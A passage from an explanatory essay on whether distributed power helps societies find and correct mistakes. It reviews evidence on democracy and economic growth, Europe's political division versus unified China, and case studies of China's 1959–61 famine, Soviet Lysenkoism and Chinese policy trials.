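Later work has mostly supported a positive effect but left its size uncertain. Eberhardt's comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth* showed that the result was sensitive to dropping a small number of observations. Allowing the effect to differ between countries reduced the average gain to about 10%. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) also relaxed some of the original assumptions and got similar estimates of the immediate effect. It reproduces an original long-run estimate of 21.2% with a standard error of 7.2, so even on the original assumptions the gain could plausibly be between 7% and 35%.

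A more serious challenge concerns why countries became democracies. The Living Library's *Democracy does not cause growth* summarises an Inter-American Development Bank paper based on a survey of 165 experts on individual countries. The paper used the survey to separate transitions that economic turmoil had helped to cause from those with other causes, and found no sign that democracy had helped growth after the latter. If that is right, some of the apparent gain from democracy may just be recovery from a crisis. However, splitting the transitions leaves fewer to study and relies on the experts' judgement.

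The relationship between democracy and growth may also have changed. Between 2001 and 2013, more democratic countries tended to grow more slowly. Satellite measurements of night-time light showed the same pattern, so false official statistics do not explain it.

Doucette (2025), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, used simulations and found that studies that follow countries over time can reliably detect only very strong effects. A study that finds no benefit from democracy is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

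Separating autocracies by how power is held may be more useful than treating them all alike. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) distinguishes personalist autocracies, where one person or a small group holds power, from institutionalised ones, where a ruling party or other institutions limit the leader. From 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. Growth varied more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies.

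They then allowed for earlier output and for lasting differences between countries. Whenever autocracies did worse than democracies, personalist regimes accounted for the difference. But only two of the six measures of personal power showed this clearly in the main analysis, and the measures often differ on who counts as a personalist ruler. Mao, for example, counts as one under only some of them.

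Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) found in *The Political U* that hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, had about 20% lower GDP per person than either full democracies or full autocracies. Their data covered about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024. One explanation is that several powerful groups can each take money from the economy while none of them bears the whole cost. The gap persisted in countries that had been hybrids for a long time, so it is not just a temporary effect of changing governments.

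Blattman and colleagues found that personal power mattered more than whether an autocracy was full or hybrid, so the two papers disagree about which autocracies do worst. Both suggest that some autocracies grow about as fast as democracies on average. The case for distributed power is therefore stronger on disasters than on average growth.

### Poverty, oil, war and false statistics

Autocracies differ from democracies in ways that could make their growth more erratic no matter who governed them. They tend to be poorer, and poor countries have more volatile growth. Many depend on oil. Equatorial Guinea was among the ten fastest-growing economies in the 1990s and among the ten slowest after 2010, when oil prices fell. War destroys output, and the recovery can look like a boom, as it did in Angola and Iraq in the 2000s.

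Poverty alone does not seem to explain the pattern, which appears in most periods even among relatively poor countries. Regressions covering 163 countries and 223 years control for more of the differences between countries. They use an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1, on which Venezuela scored 0.23 and Uruguay 0.86 in 2019. The predicted chance that output per person will fall in a given year is 8.5 percentage points lower at Uruguay's score than at Venezuela's. Such falls occurred in 28.6% of all years in the data. The predicted chance of a fall of more than 5% is 4.8 points lower, and falls that large occurred in 8.8% of years.

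Allowing for oil, minerals and armed conflict slightly weakens the results on crises and hardly changes those on volatility. This adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because an unconstrained ruler can start a war or leave the economy dependent on oil. The result for average growth is less robust. The same change in score adds almost one point a year in one version of the analysis, but the gain is not statistically significant in another that allows for worldwide shocks in each year.

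Growth also becomes steadier when the same country becomes more democratic, so fixed features such as climate cannot be the whole explanation. But this effect is only about a third as large as the one found by comparing different countries, so much of the raw gap probably reflects lasting differences between them. Volatility stays roughly level across the lower half of the democracy scale and falls sharply only in the upper half, so a few limited checks on a ruler may do little to prevent crises.

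Autocracies also publish less reliable figures, which make them look better on average than they are. Comparisons with night-time light suggest that dictatorships overstate annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The economist Luis Martinez estimated that the most authoritarian governments report growth rates 1.15 to 1.3 times the true rate.

The effect of exaggeration on the spread of growth is harder to predict. If a government multiplied every growth rate by 1.3, the measured variance would rise by 69%, since variance depends on the square of each difference from the average. Exaggeration could therefore make autocracies look more volatile than they are, though the effect is far too small to explain the fourfold gap of 1990 to 2009. Governments that hide their slumps would make autocracies look less volatile. Some of the worst performers, such as North Korea under Kim Jong Il, are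 missing from the data.

### Correction, diversification or caution

Growth could be steadier in democracies without anyone correcting a mistake. *Income, democracy and output growth volatility revisited* describes two explanations from earlier research. One is that democracies avoid harmful policies and cope better with shocks and social conflict. The other is that their economies are more varied, so a fall in the price of one product does less damage. Democratic politicians may also be more cautious. Caplan writes in a blog post that "mediocrity and compromise" prevail in democracies, while a dictator can quickly do great good or great harm.

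Easterly and Pennings's estimates allow a rough test of how much of the difference comes from having a few powerful leaders of unequal ability. The table divides the variance of a country's average growth over a decade into its sources, assuming one leader governs throughout.

| Source of variance | Autocracies | Established democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between leaders | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Lasting differences between countries | 0.5 | 0.2 |
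| Year-to-year swings, averaged over ten years | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 4.8 | 1.9 |

Differences between leaders account for only about a quarter of the gap between the two totals, and year-to-year swings account for more than 60%. In *Benevolent Autocrats*, Easterly similarly found that growth varies far more within leaders' terms than between leaders, especially in autocracies. Differences in rulers' ability, which Sah compares to those among investment managers, therefore seem to explain only a minority of the gap. An erratic ruler could cause some of the yearly swings, but so could oil prices, harvests and wars.

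Caution explains some of the pattern, since democracies have fewer booms as well as fewer slumps. But if caution were the main reason, we might expect democracies to grow more slowly, and the long-run averages do not show this. Autocrats with strong growth records are rare and mostly took over economies that were already doing well, while those with poor records seem to have done real damage. Constraining rulers may therefore avoid a good deal of harm without preventing many economic miracles.

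It is less clear which constraints do this. Jones and Olken found that leaders mattered most where there were no parties or legislature to restrain them. But Knutsen found that autocracies did not grow faster if they had stronger legislatures or relied on a wider group of supporters. Single-party regimes grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies. A legislature may have no real power to stop a ruler, whereas senior members of a ruling party sometimes do.

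Preventing harm is also different from correcting it, though both would make growth steadier. If a parliament refuses to pass a harmful policy, the country avoids a slump just as Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy avoids a bad project, and nobody has to notice or reverse a mistake. If the policy passes and voters remove the government two years later, the country has a short slump instead of a long one. To tell prevention from correction, researchers would need to know when each harmful policy began, how soon people could see the damage, and who ended the policy.

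## Whether Europe's division explains its lead over unified China

Knutsen's growth figures start around 1800, when Britain was industrialising and the gap between Western Europe and China was widening fast. Since Montesquieu and Hume in the eighteenth century, many writers have traced Europe's success to the division of power between its countries rather than within them. They argue that rivalry among its states made Europe inventive, while a single empire held China back. If they are right, this is the largest known case of distributed power helping people find mistakes.

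### Rival rulers and a shared Republic of Letters

In the late Middle Ages, European scholars treated Aristotle and other ancient writers as authorities, and anyone who contradicted them risked a charge of heresy. By about 1700, scholars had given up most of ancient science. Mokyr (2017) argues in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* that the defenders of the old learning failed to prevent this partly because they could not coordinate. The Jesuits wanted to suppress Copernican astronomy but could not do so north of the Alps. A scholar in trouble could publish abroad or move to another state.

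Rulers welcomed such people because famous scholars brought a court prestige, and many could also practise medicine or improve gunnery. In 1666 both Louis XIV of France and the king of Poland offered well-paid posts to the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani. The Grand Duke of Tuscany kept him by making him court mathematician.

A ruler who knew no mathematics could still tell which mathematicians to hire, because scholars judged one another's work. They corresponded across Europe in a network they called the Republic of Letters. They credited each discovery to whoever published it first, so they had little to gain by keeping their results secret. The network worked much like Polanyi's chains of scientists, in which each scientist judges their neighbours' work.

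Mokyr's argument depends on both political division and this common market for ideas. Under a single European ruler, one censor might have silenced the whole network. Without the network, an exile would have arrived in a new country unknown, and a discovery made in Florence might have stayed there.

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher, benefited from both. In 1681 Louis XIV's government closed the Protestant academy where Bayle taught. He moved to Rotterdam, which gave him a teaching post, and in 1684 he started a journal of book reviews called *News from the Republic of Letters*. The French authorities burned one of his books but could not reach him. They arrested his brother Jacob, a pastor, who died in prison in 1685. Even Rotterdam dismissed Bayle from his post in 1693, after a fellow refugee attacked his views, but he stayed in the city and finished the dictionary that made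 him famous.

The Chinese scholar Wang Xihou had no such refuge. He compiled a dictionary that criticised an official one and printed the taboo personal name of the Kangxi emperor. Kangxi's grandson, the Qianlong emperor, had him executed in 1777. At the time, the court was collecting books from all over China for an imperial library, and it destroyed almost 3,000 works that it considered hostile to the ruling Manchus. Qianlong's orders bound every printer in the empire, whereas printers in Amsterdam could still publish books that were banned in Paris.

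Europe's scholars sometimes replaced one false theory with another. The Swiss physician Paracelsus and his followers dismissed ancient medicine, but their patients probably fared little better. German chemists replaced the four Greek elements with a new set that included phlogiston, a substance that supposedly flowed out of things as they burned. Lavoisier's experiments led chemists to discard phlogiston about a century later.

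### Scheidel's argument that Europe escaped a second Rome

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues more broadly that nearly everything that might explain Europe's later growth, including its parliaments, self-governing cities and overseas trade, depended on nobody rebuilding the Roman Empire. Koyama (2021) reviews the argument in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*.

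Two thousand years ago, Rome and Han China were similar empires with professional officials and standing armies, and both later collapsed. The Sui dynasty reunified China in the sixth century, and new dynasties could revive the old land tax. In Western Europe, the Roman tax system gradually disappeared. Kings who could not raise much money had to bargain with nobles, cities and the Church, and representative assemblies grew out of that bargaining. Anyone trying to reunite Western Europe would have had to overcome all of these groups and create a tax system from scratch.

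Nobody can rerun history to test this, so Scheidel asks how much of it would have had to be different for Europe to end up under one ruler. He keeps each imagined change as small as possible and avoids arguments that depend on a chain of further consequences. If a small change would have produced a second empire, Europe's division was an accident, but if only large changes would have done so, it had deeper causes.

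Scheidel thinks the best chance of stopping Rome's rise would have been for Alexander the Great to march west in the late fourth century BC. After Rome fell, the emperor Justinian perhaps came closest to restoring it, but invasions and plague undid his conquests in the sixth century. Even if the Mongols had defeated Europe's armies, they would probably have left Europe divided, because Mongol armies needed about ten horses for every man and could not sustain that many so far from the steppe. When the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon later tried to dominate the continent, other powers combined against them.

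Scheidel also contrasts European exploration with the fleets that China's Ming dynasty sent across the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433. In a passage that Koyama quotes, he calls the voyages "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". The court launched them at enormous expense for no material gain, and ended them as soon as its politics changed. On that description, the court quickly corrected a waste of money by ending them. But because China had a single court, no rival Chinese ruler could send out ships for a better purpose.

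Europe had several courts, and a project needed only one supporter, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. The Portuguese crown rejected Christopher Columbus's plan to reach Asia by sailing west, and its advisers were right that he had badly underestimated the distance. The Spanish crown made the mistake of backing him, but profited greatly because he happened to find a continent that neither side knew about.

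Koyama finds Scheidel's emphasis on division fairly persuasive, and accepts that after Rome fell, the chances of a new European empire were low and kept declining. He acknowledges that his own work makes similar arguments, so he is not a neutral judge. His main reservation is that nobody yet knows how much division mattered, or for which developments it was essential. He also points out that nobody has worked out with equal care what would have happened if China had stayed divided.

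### Why unity brought both stability and larger collapses

Unity had advantages for China. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) explains them with a model in which a continent is a straight line that outsiders can attack from one end or both. Each state has one capital, and its army becomes less effective the further it is from the capital.

If a severe threat comes from only one side of a region, a small state on that side may go bankrupt trying to resist it, while an empire can draw on taxes from the whole region. If smaller threats come from both sides, two states can defend the frontiers more cheaply than an empire that has to defend both from one distant capital. China's main threat came from nomads on the steppe to its north. Western Europe faced Vikings, Magyars and Muslim armies from different directions.

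The historical record broadly fits the model. A single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the 1,800 years after AD 1, while Europe had 114 states by 1300. Each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher chance that China would be unified in the long run.

Rival states also arm against each other, so they tax more heavily, but their armies protect more of the continent. In the model, an empire with no equal to compete with defends only as many people as it must to prevent a revolution, and it may cut taxes to keep the rest content. In 1750 European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person in tax, while China's collected about 12. The model predicts that an empire's low taxes let its population grow faster in peacetime, but that invasions do it more damage.

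Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe. China's population fell by about 30 million, to 75 million, during the Mongol invasions. The Black Death was Europe's only continent-wide population collapse after the fall of Rome. These figures are rough, partly because a collapsing dynasty lost the ability to count its subjects. Official records show China's population falling from more than 50 million to 7 million in the third century, while a modern estimate puts the low point at 23 million.

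These larger swings resemble Sah's prediction that results vary more under centralised rule, but they have a different cause. China suffers larger collapses in the model because one state's defences protect fewer people than several rival armies would. The model does not include differences between good and bad rulers.

### A simulation of why Europe stayed divided

Other scholars give more weight to mountains, coastlines and farmland than to nomads. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, test that explanation with a computer simulation. They divide the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 km, about a day's walk. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC. The simulation then runs for 500 rounds of five years each, up to AD 1500:

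1. Each hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbour. Fertile land is more likely to be fought over.
2. If the two hexagons belong to different states, there is a war. The state with more productive land in total is more likely to win. On easy ground, two equal states each win half the time. On very rugged ground each wins one time in six, and the other wars end without a conquest.
3. The winner takes the disputed hexagon.
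4. Hexagons on a state's border may break away, especially if the border is long or the terrain is difficult.

The simulation includes chance, so the researchers ran it 30 times. They measured unity with an index that equals 1 if one state holds a whole region and 0.2 if five equal states share it. On average, China passed 0.5 after about 300 rounds and was close to 1 by the end, while Europe was still at about 0.2. The researchers then removed parts of the geography to see which mattered.

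| Barriers (mountains, seas, harsh climates) | Quality of farmland | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Realistic | China unifies and Europe stays divided |
| None | Realistic | Both unify, but Europe does so centuries later |
| Realistic | The same everywhere | China unifies and Europe stays divided |
| None | The same everywhere | Both unify at a similar pace |

Either feature alone was therefore enough to make China unify sooner. Northern China has a large fertile plain with few barriers across it, from which one state could dominate the rest. Europe has several smaller centres, such as Italy and Spain, separated from their neighbours by mountains or seas. China unified even in the basic version, which has no special threat from the steppe, so nomads may have mattered less than Ko and colleagues suggest.

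The simulation explains Europe's division but not its growth, because it does not include inventions, books or wages. It still helps the wider thesis by making it less likely that some other cause both divided Europe and made it rich. But the same geography could have encouraged growth in ways other than division, such as by giving Europe a long coastline for trade.

### One industrial revolution

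Voth points out in *Culture and the Great Escape*, a forthcoming handbook chapter, that "going first only happens once". Europe differed from China in religion, family structure, diet and much else, and statistics cannot show which difference mattered when there is only one case.

Defenders can look for other periods when many small states competed. Koyama mentions classical Greece and medieval Italy, both of which prospered. By one estimate, Britain's income per person did not exceed that of fifteenth-century Italy until after 1800. But neither Greece nor Italy industrialised at the time. Koyama says this is because city-states were too small to pay for their defence against larger neighbours, whereas later Europe had many medium-sized states.

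Researchers can also test parts of the mechanism separately. Voth cites several studies that found the Catholic Church's list of banned books reduced publishing and intellectual progress. Their findings support Mokyr's claim that censorship does harm. They also mean that censors in a divided Europe often succeeded locally, even if they could not silence the whole continent.

### Divided regions that did not industrialise, and a unified one that invented

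India and the Middle East were also divided for long periods. Mokyr replies that Europe combined division with cultural unity, since educated Europeans shared Latin, the classics and, mostly, Christianity. This reply is reasonable but would be more convincing if someone had measured how much less scholars exchanged ideas elsewhere. Arabic also connected scholars across many Muslim states. Voth asks whether anyone can be sure that scholars and craftsmen in eleventh-century Cairo shared ideas less openly than Europeans later did.

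Song China (960–1279) is a problem for the thesis because its cities and trade flourished under imperial rule, and its people used gunpowder, the compass and movable type. Koyama calls such periods "efflorescences", in which trade and cities grow for a time without leading to continuous innovation. Defenders can add that the Song never ruled all of China and had powerful rivals to the north, but if China was divided too, the contrast with Europe is weaker. The historian Tonio Andrade argues that China was often divided and at war before 1683, and that its military technology kept pace with Europe's for much of that time.

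### Coal, colonies and coercion

Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that England should be compared with China's richest region, the lower Yangzi, and that the two had similar living standards until well into the eighteenth century. In his view, England then pulled ahead largely by luck. It had coal close to its industries, while China's main coalfields were far from the Yangzi. Trade with the Americas also supplied England with cotton and sugar, which it would have needed vast amounts of its own land to replace.

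Later research has weakened parts of this argument. Voth sees strong evidence that Europe's lead began before the nineteenth century. He also reports a study of English counties in which the supply of skilled craftsmen, but not closeness to coal, predicted textile employment. But a comparison within England cannot show whether cheap coal gave the whole country an advantage over China.

On colonies, Scheidel replies that rivalry drove European states overseas. Mokyr similarly argues that better technology made colonial conquest possible, and that Europeans developed much of their military technology by fighting each other. Both replies connect colonies to division through war rather than through better judgement, and neither explains where the coal was.

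Mokyr says political division also did Europeans enormous harm, and notes that the French religious wars and the Thirty Years War ruined many prosperous regions. He still considers the division indispensable to Europe's intellectual development.

Voth thinks the same rivalry may also have helped industry by preparing people for the discipline of factory work, where one absent worker could disrupt everyone else. European states competed to drill soldiers and collect taxes, and their schools and churches taught obedience. Prussia introduced compulsory schooling in 1763 and often employed retired sergeants as teachers. By 1910 an English textile worker did as much work as four or five in China or India on nearly identical machines, though hunger may explain some of that gap.

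Voth thinks this account and Mokyr's complement each other, but suspects further research will find more coercion than enlightenment. He finds claims about science and high culture especially hard to test. Mokyr's examples include James Watt, the instrument maker who improved the steam engine with advice from two Scottish scientists. Local archives suggest that Watt was unusual and most businessmen who attended scientific lectures did so for entertainment. But Voth's account has a similar weakness, since he does not show that Chinese or Indian workers were drilled less because their states had fewer rivals.

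### How much of the thesis concerns correcting mistakes

The market for ideas is the part of the thesis most clearly about error correction. Leading scholars were wrong about the heavens and the circulation of the blood, and critics out of reach of hostile authorities could publish evidence of the errors and persuade others. For science between 1500 and 1700, this supports Mill's case for free criticism.

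The thesis offers much less evidence that division corrected rulers' mistakes. Bayle's move to Rotterdam saved his work but did not change French policy. Louis XIV banned Protestant worship altogether in 1685, and many skilled Protestants took their trades to rival countries. The king also lost many of the people most likely to complain, as Hirschman's account of exit would suggest. France did not restore Protestants' civil status until 1787.

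War punished some bad decisions, because a state with poor gunnery or a corrupt treasury could lose territory. But it rewarded rulers for winning wars, whether or not their subjects were better off. It could also destroy a state that was well run but small, as happened to the Italian cities.

Error correction therefore seems to explain much of Europe's progress in science, but little of the quality of its governments before 1800. For the industrial revolution, its contribution was probably somewhere in between, and war, taxation and the luck of having coal and reaching America also played a part. The size of that contribution depends mainly on how much inventors drew on science.

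## Four cases of large mistakes and how they were or were not corrected

We can seldom tell from growth figures or the long history of Europe who first noticed a mistake or what made someone end it. For some modern mistakes, the records are good enough to trace each step from noticing the mistake to learning from it. This section covers four cases: China's famine of 1959–61, the Soviet campaign against genetics, China's policy trials since 1978 and the financial crisis of 2008. These are famous cases and not a representative sample, so they can show how correction fails but not how often it does.

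### China's Great Leap famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. Officials merged farms into huge communes, moved farm workers into steelmaking and fed villagers in communal kitchens. The famine that followed killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, nearly all of them in the countryside.

The harvest fell by about 15% per person in 1959, and the government took more grain than before. But Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that the countryside as a whole still had enough to eat. After the government took its share, rural people had an average of 2,329 calories a day from the 1959 harvest. Meng and colleagues estimate that the population, including children and old people, needed an average of about 804 calories a day per person to survive and 1,871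 for heavy work and healthy growth. To push the average below the survival level, the government would have had to take 73% of the harvest, more than three times the reported share. So millions starved because some places had far less food than others.

During the famine, the best farming regions often had the least food. In normal years, a province's death rate had little to do with how much grain it grew per person, but during the famine more people died in the more productive provinces. Because local officials had exaggerated their harvests, Meng and colleagues estimated grain production from weather, soil, land area and population. Using 1990 census data from 511 counties, they also found that fewer people born around the famine had survived in counties with better growing conditions.

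They explain this pattern with an example of two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of food. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five. It fixes in advance how much food it takes from each region, so that all three can expect equal shares.

| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest (20% lower) | 200 | 136 | 0 |
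| Taken or received every year | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Even the bad harvest of 336 tons would feed everyone, and dividing it equally would give each place 112 tons. Region A goes hungry because its harvest falls by 50 tons while the government still takes 106 tons.

China's planners often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so they based quotas on figures at least two years old and could not adjust quickly. About seven men on the Party's Standing Committee made nearly all grain decisions. A purge in 1957 had removed many statisticians, and Mao cut the committee's meetings from twice a week to six times a year.

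Fixed quotas also had a sensible purpose. Village leaders under-reported harvests to keep grain and over-reported them to win promotion, and they had less reason to lie when quotas didn't depend on their reports. Meng and colleagues estimate that the rigid quotas explain 32–43% of the famine deaths.

Officials' ambition may have been one of those causes. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, published in the American Political Science Review in 2011, the economists James Kung and Shuo Chen argued that provincial leaders who were only alternate members of the Party's Central Committee took more grain than full members because they had more to gain from promotion. They attributed about 16% of the deaths to this. In 2023 the journal's editors warned that errors may make the article's core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), Kung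 used a different method and found an even larger gap between alternate and full members near the borderline between the two ranks. Ambition remains a plausible cause, but the 16% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

### Criticism at Lushan

Villagers noticed the food shortage long before statisticians could. Some news of it reached China's leaders in July 1959, when they met at Lushan and the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a letter to Mao. Early in the meeting, Mao seemed ready to change the policy substantially, according to Teiwes and Sun's *Lushan Conference, July–August 1959*.

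In *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, Mao (1959) answered his critics with both confession and threats. He accepted the main responsibility for a steel campaign that had sent 90 million people "into battle", and rejected the idea that nobody could contradict the Chairman. But he warned that the state would collapse if newspapers reported one error from each of the country's 700,000 production brigades. He told wavering colleagues that they were close to becoming "rightists", a label that had ruined many careers two years earlier. He said he had always attacked people who attacked him, and had now learnt to listen for a week or two before doing so.

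The Party dismissed Peng and began a campaign against people with similar views. The government ignored Peng's warning when it collected grain that autumn, although Meng and colleagues think that heeding it could have reduced deaths. Mao now also had an interest in continuing the mistaken policy, because he could not change course without admitting that Peng had been right.

The death rate peaked in the spring of 1960, and China's government did not respond systematically until that summer. It sent workers back to the fields and let households cook for themselves and grow sweet potatoes. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending grain to the countryside, which used up 30 million tons of reserves. That year China also began to import more grain than it exported. The leaders changed course after the damage had become too large to deny. Nobody had voted them out or overthrown them, and Mao remained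 in power.

The Party corrected its grain policy more than its treatment of criticism. The government's share of the harvest fell from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965, but officials kept setting quotas in much the same way. Party propaganda blamed the weather and corrupt local officials.

In January 1962 the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, told a conference of 7,000 officials that many of the concrete points in Peng's letter were correct. But he defended the campaign against Peng, whom he accused of plotting to take over the Party. He said others who had made the same points could be forgiven because they had not joined the plot. Schoenhals and Stone (1990), in *More Edited Records*, took this passage from a Red Guard pamphlet because the official edition of Liu's works leaves it out. They also doubt the charges against Peng.

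At the same conference, according to China Books Review, the Beijing leader Peng Zhen complained that Party members did not dare to criticise anyone, and asked for some self-criticism of Mao's mistakes too. Four years later Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which drove both Liu and Peng Zhen from power, and Liu died in custody.

### Sen's claim about famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen thinks a free press and elections would have prevented the disaster. *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999) states that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Famines are fairly easy to prevent, for example by offering paid public work so that poor people can buy food, and a government that faces elections and hostile newspapers has a strong reason to prevent them. India had its last major famine in 1943, under British rule. China's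 leaders had no opposition party to challenge them, and they left their policies uncorrected for three years.

Sen's explanation fits well with that of Meng and colleagues. Newspapers could have reported empty village kitchens within days, while the planners waited a year for figures. But reporting would have helped little if the government had no reason to act on it, which is why Sen emphasizes elections so strongly.

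The evidence broadly supports the claim, though some cases fit it poorly. The World Peace Foundation sorted 22 famines by type of government. Thirteen occurred in autocracies without meaningful elections, eight in autocracies that held unfree elections, and only one in an electoral democracy, during the Boko Haram insurgency in north-eastern Nigeria in 2016. The count does not adjust for autocracies being more often poor or at war, so it probably exaggerates how much democracy itself protects against famine.

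*Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) also questions Sen's account of India, using the case of Bihar state in 1966–67. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* reports one explanation, that the government failed to act on a well-publicised problem because the people affected were few and had little political influence. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008) found that the country had a free press, competing parties and a government that was paying attention to food. It attributes the famine to worsening relations with the foreign donors the government depended on.

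Some estimates put the deaths in Malawi below a thousand, so the famine there may not count as "substantial". But the rule becomes hard to refute if every exception is too small to count. A safer version is that democracies very rarely let millions starve, but may neglect a group whose votes matter little. Sen also calls famine the easiest case for democracy's protective role. Most people can recognise starvation without expert help, but not a mistake in genetics or banking.

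### Soviet genetics under Lysenko

During the Great Leap, officials told Chinese farmers to plant seeds much closer together than usual. The idea came partly from the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who claimed that plants of the same species do not compete with each other. Lysenko rejected genetics and believed that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. In the 1930s he promised Soviet farms larger harvests if they moistened and chilled their seed before sowing.

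Soviet scientists noticed the mistake early and criticized it openly. In 1936 the agronomist Pyotr Konstantinov and two colleagues published several years of field trials in which the treatment brought little benefit. Lysenko relied largely on questionnaires filled in by farm managers, who had good reason to report success. Geneticists also argued with Lysenko at public meetings in 1936 and 1939.

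Criticism of Lysenko failed because he had Stalin's support. In 1940 the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, who died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences that the Party's Central Committee had approved his speech. Stalin had edited it himself. Universities then dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching genetics. Stalin probably backed Lysenko through an error of judgement, since he wanted larger harvests, but Lysenko's own position depended on keeping his critics quiet.

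Geneticists elsewhere kept working. American plant breeders used genetics to produce hybrid maize by crossing inbred lines, a method Lysenko rejected. In the 1950s the economist Zvi Griliches found that Iowa farmers had gone from planting hybrid seed on about 10% of their maize land to about 90% in roughly four years. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick, working in Cambridge, described the structure of DNA.

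This is close to a test of Mokyr's argument about Europe, because one state suppressed a science that flourished in others. Foreign laboratories preserved and extended the knowledge, so Soviet biologists could later learn it rather than rediscover it. But the success of genetics abroad did not quickly correct Soviet policy. The Soviet government bought hybrid maize seed from an Iowa farmer in 1955, while Lysenko was still in favour. It could copy the product without giving up the theory that the product contradicted. Vavilov, unlike Pierre Bayle, could not move to another country and go on publishing.

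About 300 Soviet scientists signed a letter against Lysenko in 1955, and he gave up the presidency of the agricultural academy the next year. But Nikita Khrushchev, who had succeeded Stalin, came to admire Lysenko too, and Lysenko got the post back in 1961. A second centre of power gave critics some protection, even within a dictatorship. The physicist Igor Kurchatov sheltered some geneticists in his atomic energy institute, which the government valued too highly to disrupt.

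Lysenko lost power only after other Soviet leaders removed Khrushchev in October 1964, for reasons that went far beyond biology. A commission then examined the records of Lysenko's experimental farm and rejected his claims about its cattle. Soviet universities resumed teaching genetics, nearly thirty years after Konstantinov's trials. It is hard to say how much the mistake reduced Soviet harvests, because collective farming, war and the climate also kept them low.

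### Policy trials in China since 1978

After Mao's death in 1976, China's leaders made much more use of local trials like the ones that preceded household farming. In *From Local Experiments to National Policy* (2008), the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann describes how central leaders let a few places try a reform, send officials to study the results, and hold up the best performers as models before extending the policy. In 1980, for example, four special economic zones began to admit foreign companies on easier terms, and in 1984 the government opened 14 coastal cities in a similar way. Heilmann calls this "experimentation under hierarchy" because localities can propose and try reforms, but central leaders decide which ones spread.

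In *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (2011), the economist Xu Chenggang explains why China was well suited to regional trials. Each Chinese region ran a fairly complete economy of its own, so a failed trial did little damage elsewhere. Soviet ministries each ran a single industry across the country, so a trial in one region could leave distant factories without parts. Chinese regions also competed with one another, although the central government appointed their leaders, so an ambitious governor had to impress superiors in Beijing rather than voters.

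Researchers disagree about whether economic success impressed those superiors. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou reported in 2005 that provincial leaders with faster growth were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found in 2012 that connections to top leaders helped people rise in the Central Committee, but found no evidence that growth did. If the 2012 finding is right, competition between regions punished failure less reliably than Xu's account requires.

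A larger study tests how much the centre learns from its trials. Becker Friedman Institute's *Policy Experimentation in China* describes how the researchers collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 trials that 98 central ministries and commissions had started. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, report three problems:

1. Ministries usually held trials in favourable places. In an earlier version of the study, Wang and Yang found that more than 80% of trials took place in areas that were economically better off than the rest.
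2. Local politicians made an extra effort during a trial, which other places did not match when the policy went national.
3. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it judged the results.

Suppose a policy raises incomes by 10% in rich counties and 2% in poor ones, and half of all counties are rich. Its true average effect is 6%. If three-quarters of the trial counties are rich, the trial will show 8%, and if local leaders' extra effort adds two points, it will show 10%. The centre might then adopt a policy that costs more than it is worth, even though nobody falsified the data.

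China's leaders had already made a much worse mistake with a similar method. The people's communes of 1958 also began as local models. Mao said at Lushan that one of the first, at Chayashan in Henan, had received about 3,000 visitors a day for three months, and that finding its regulations had felt like finding a treasure. Officials from almost all of China came to admire the commune and went home to copy it. A real trial would have kept some counties out of the communes for a few harvests and rewarded local leaders for reporting bad results.

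China's reforms after 1978 went better for several reasons that had little to do with political freedom. Leaders waited longer before extending a policy, and failure led to purges less often. Many of the results were also easy to see, such as whether a village had more grain. The Chinese record therefore refutes the strong claim that distributed trials need free elections or a free press.

Heilmann found that policy trials worked well where officials and businesses both stood to gain, as with foreign investment, but largely failed to produce good public services such as rural health care. He argued that such services need public supervision as well as firm enforcement by the central government. Rulers can learn from a trial whether a policy serves their aims. But without independent critics, a trial is a poor way to discover that the policy harms people whom local leaders would rather not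 mention, or that the rulers' aims are the problem.

### The financial crisis of 2008

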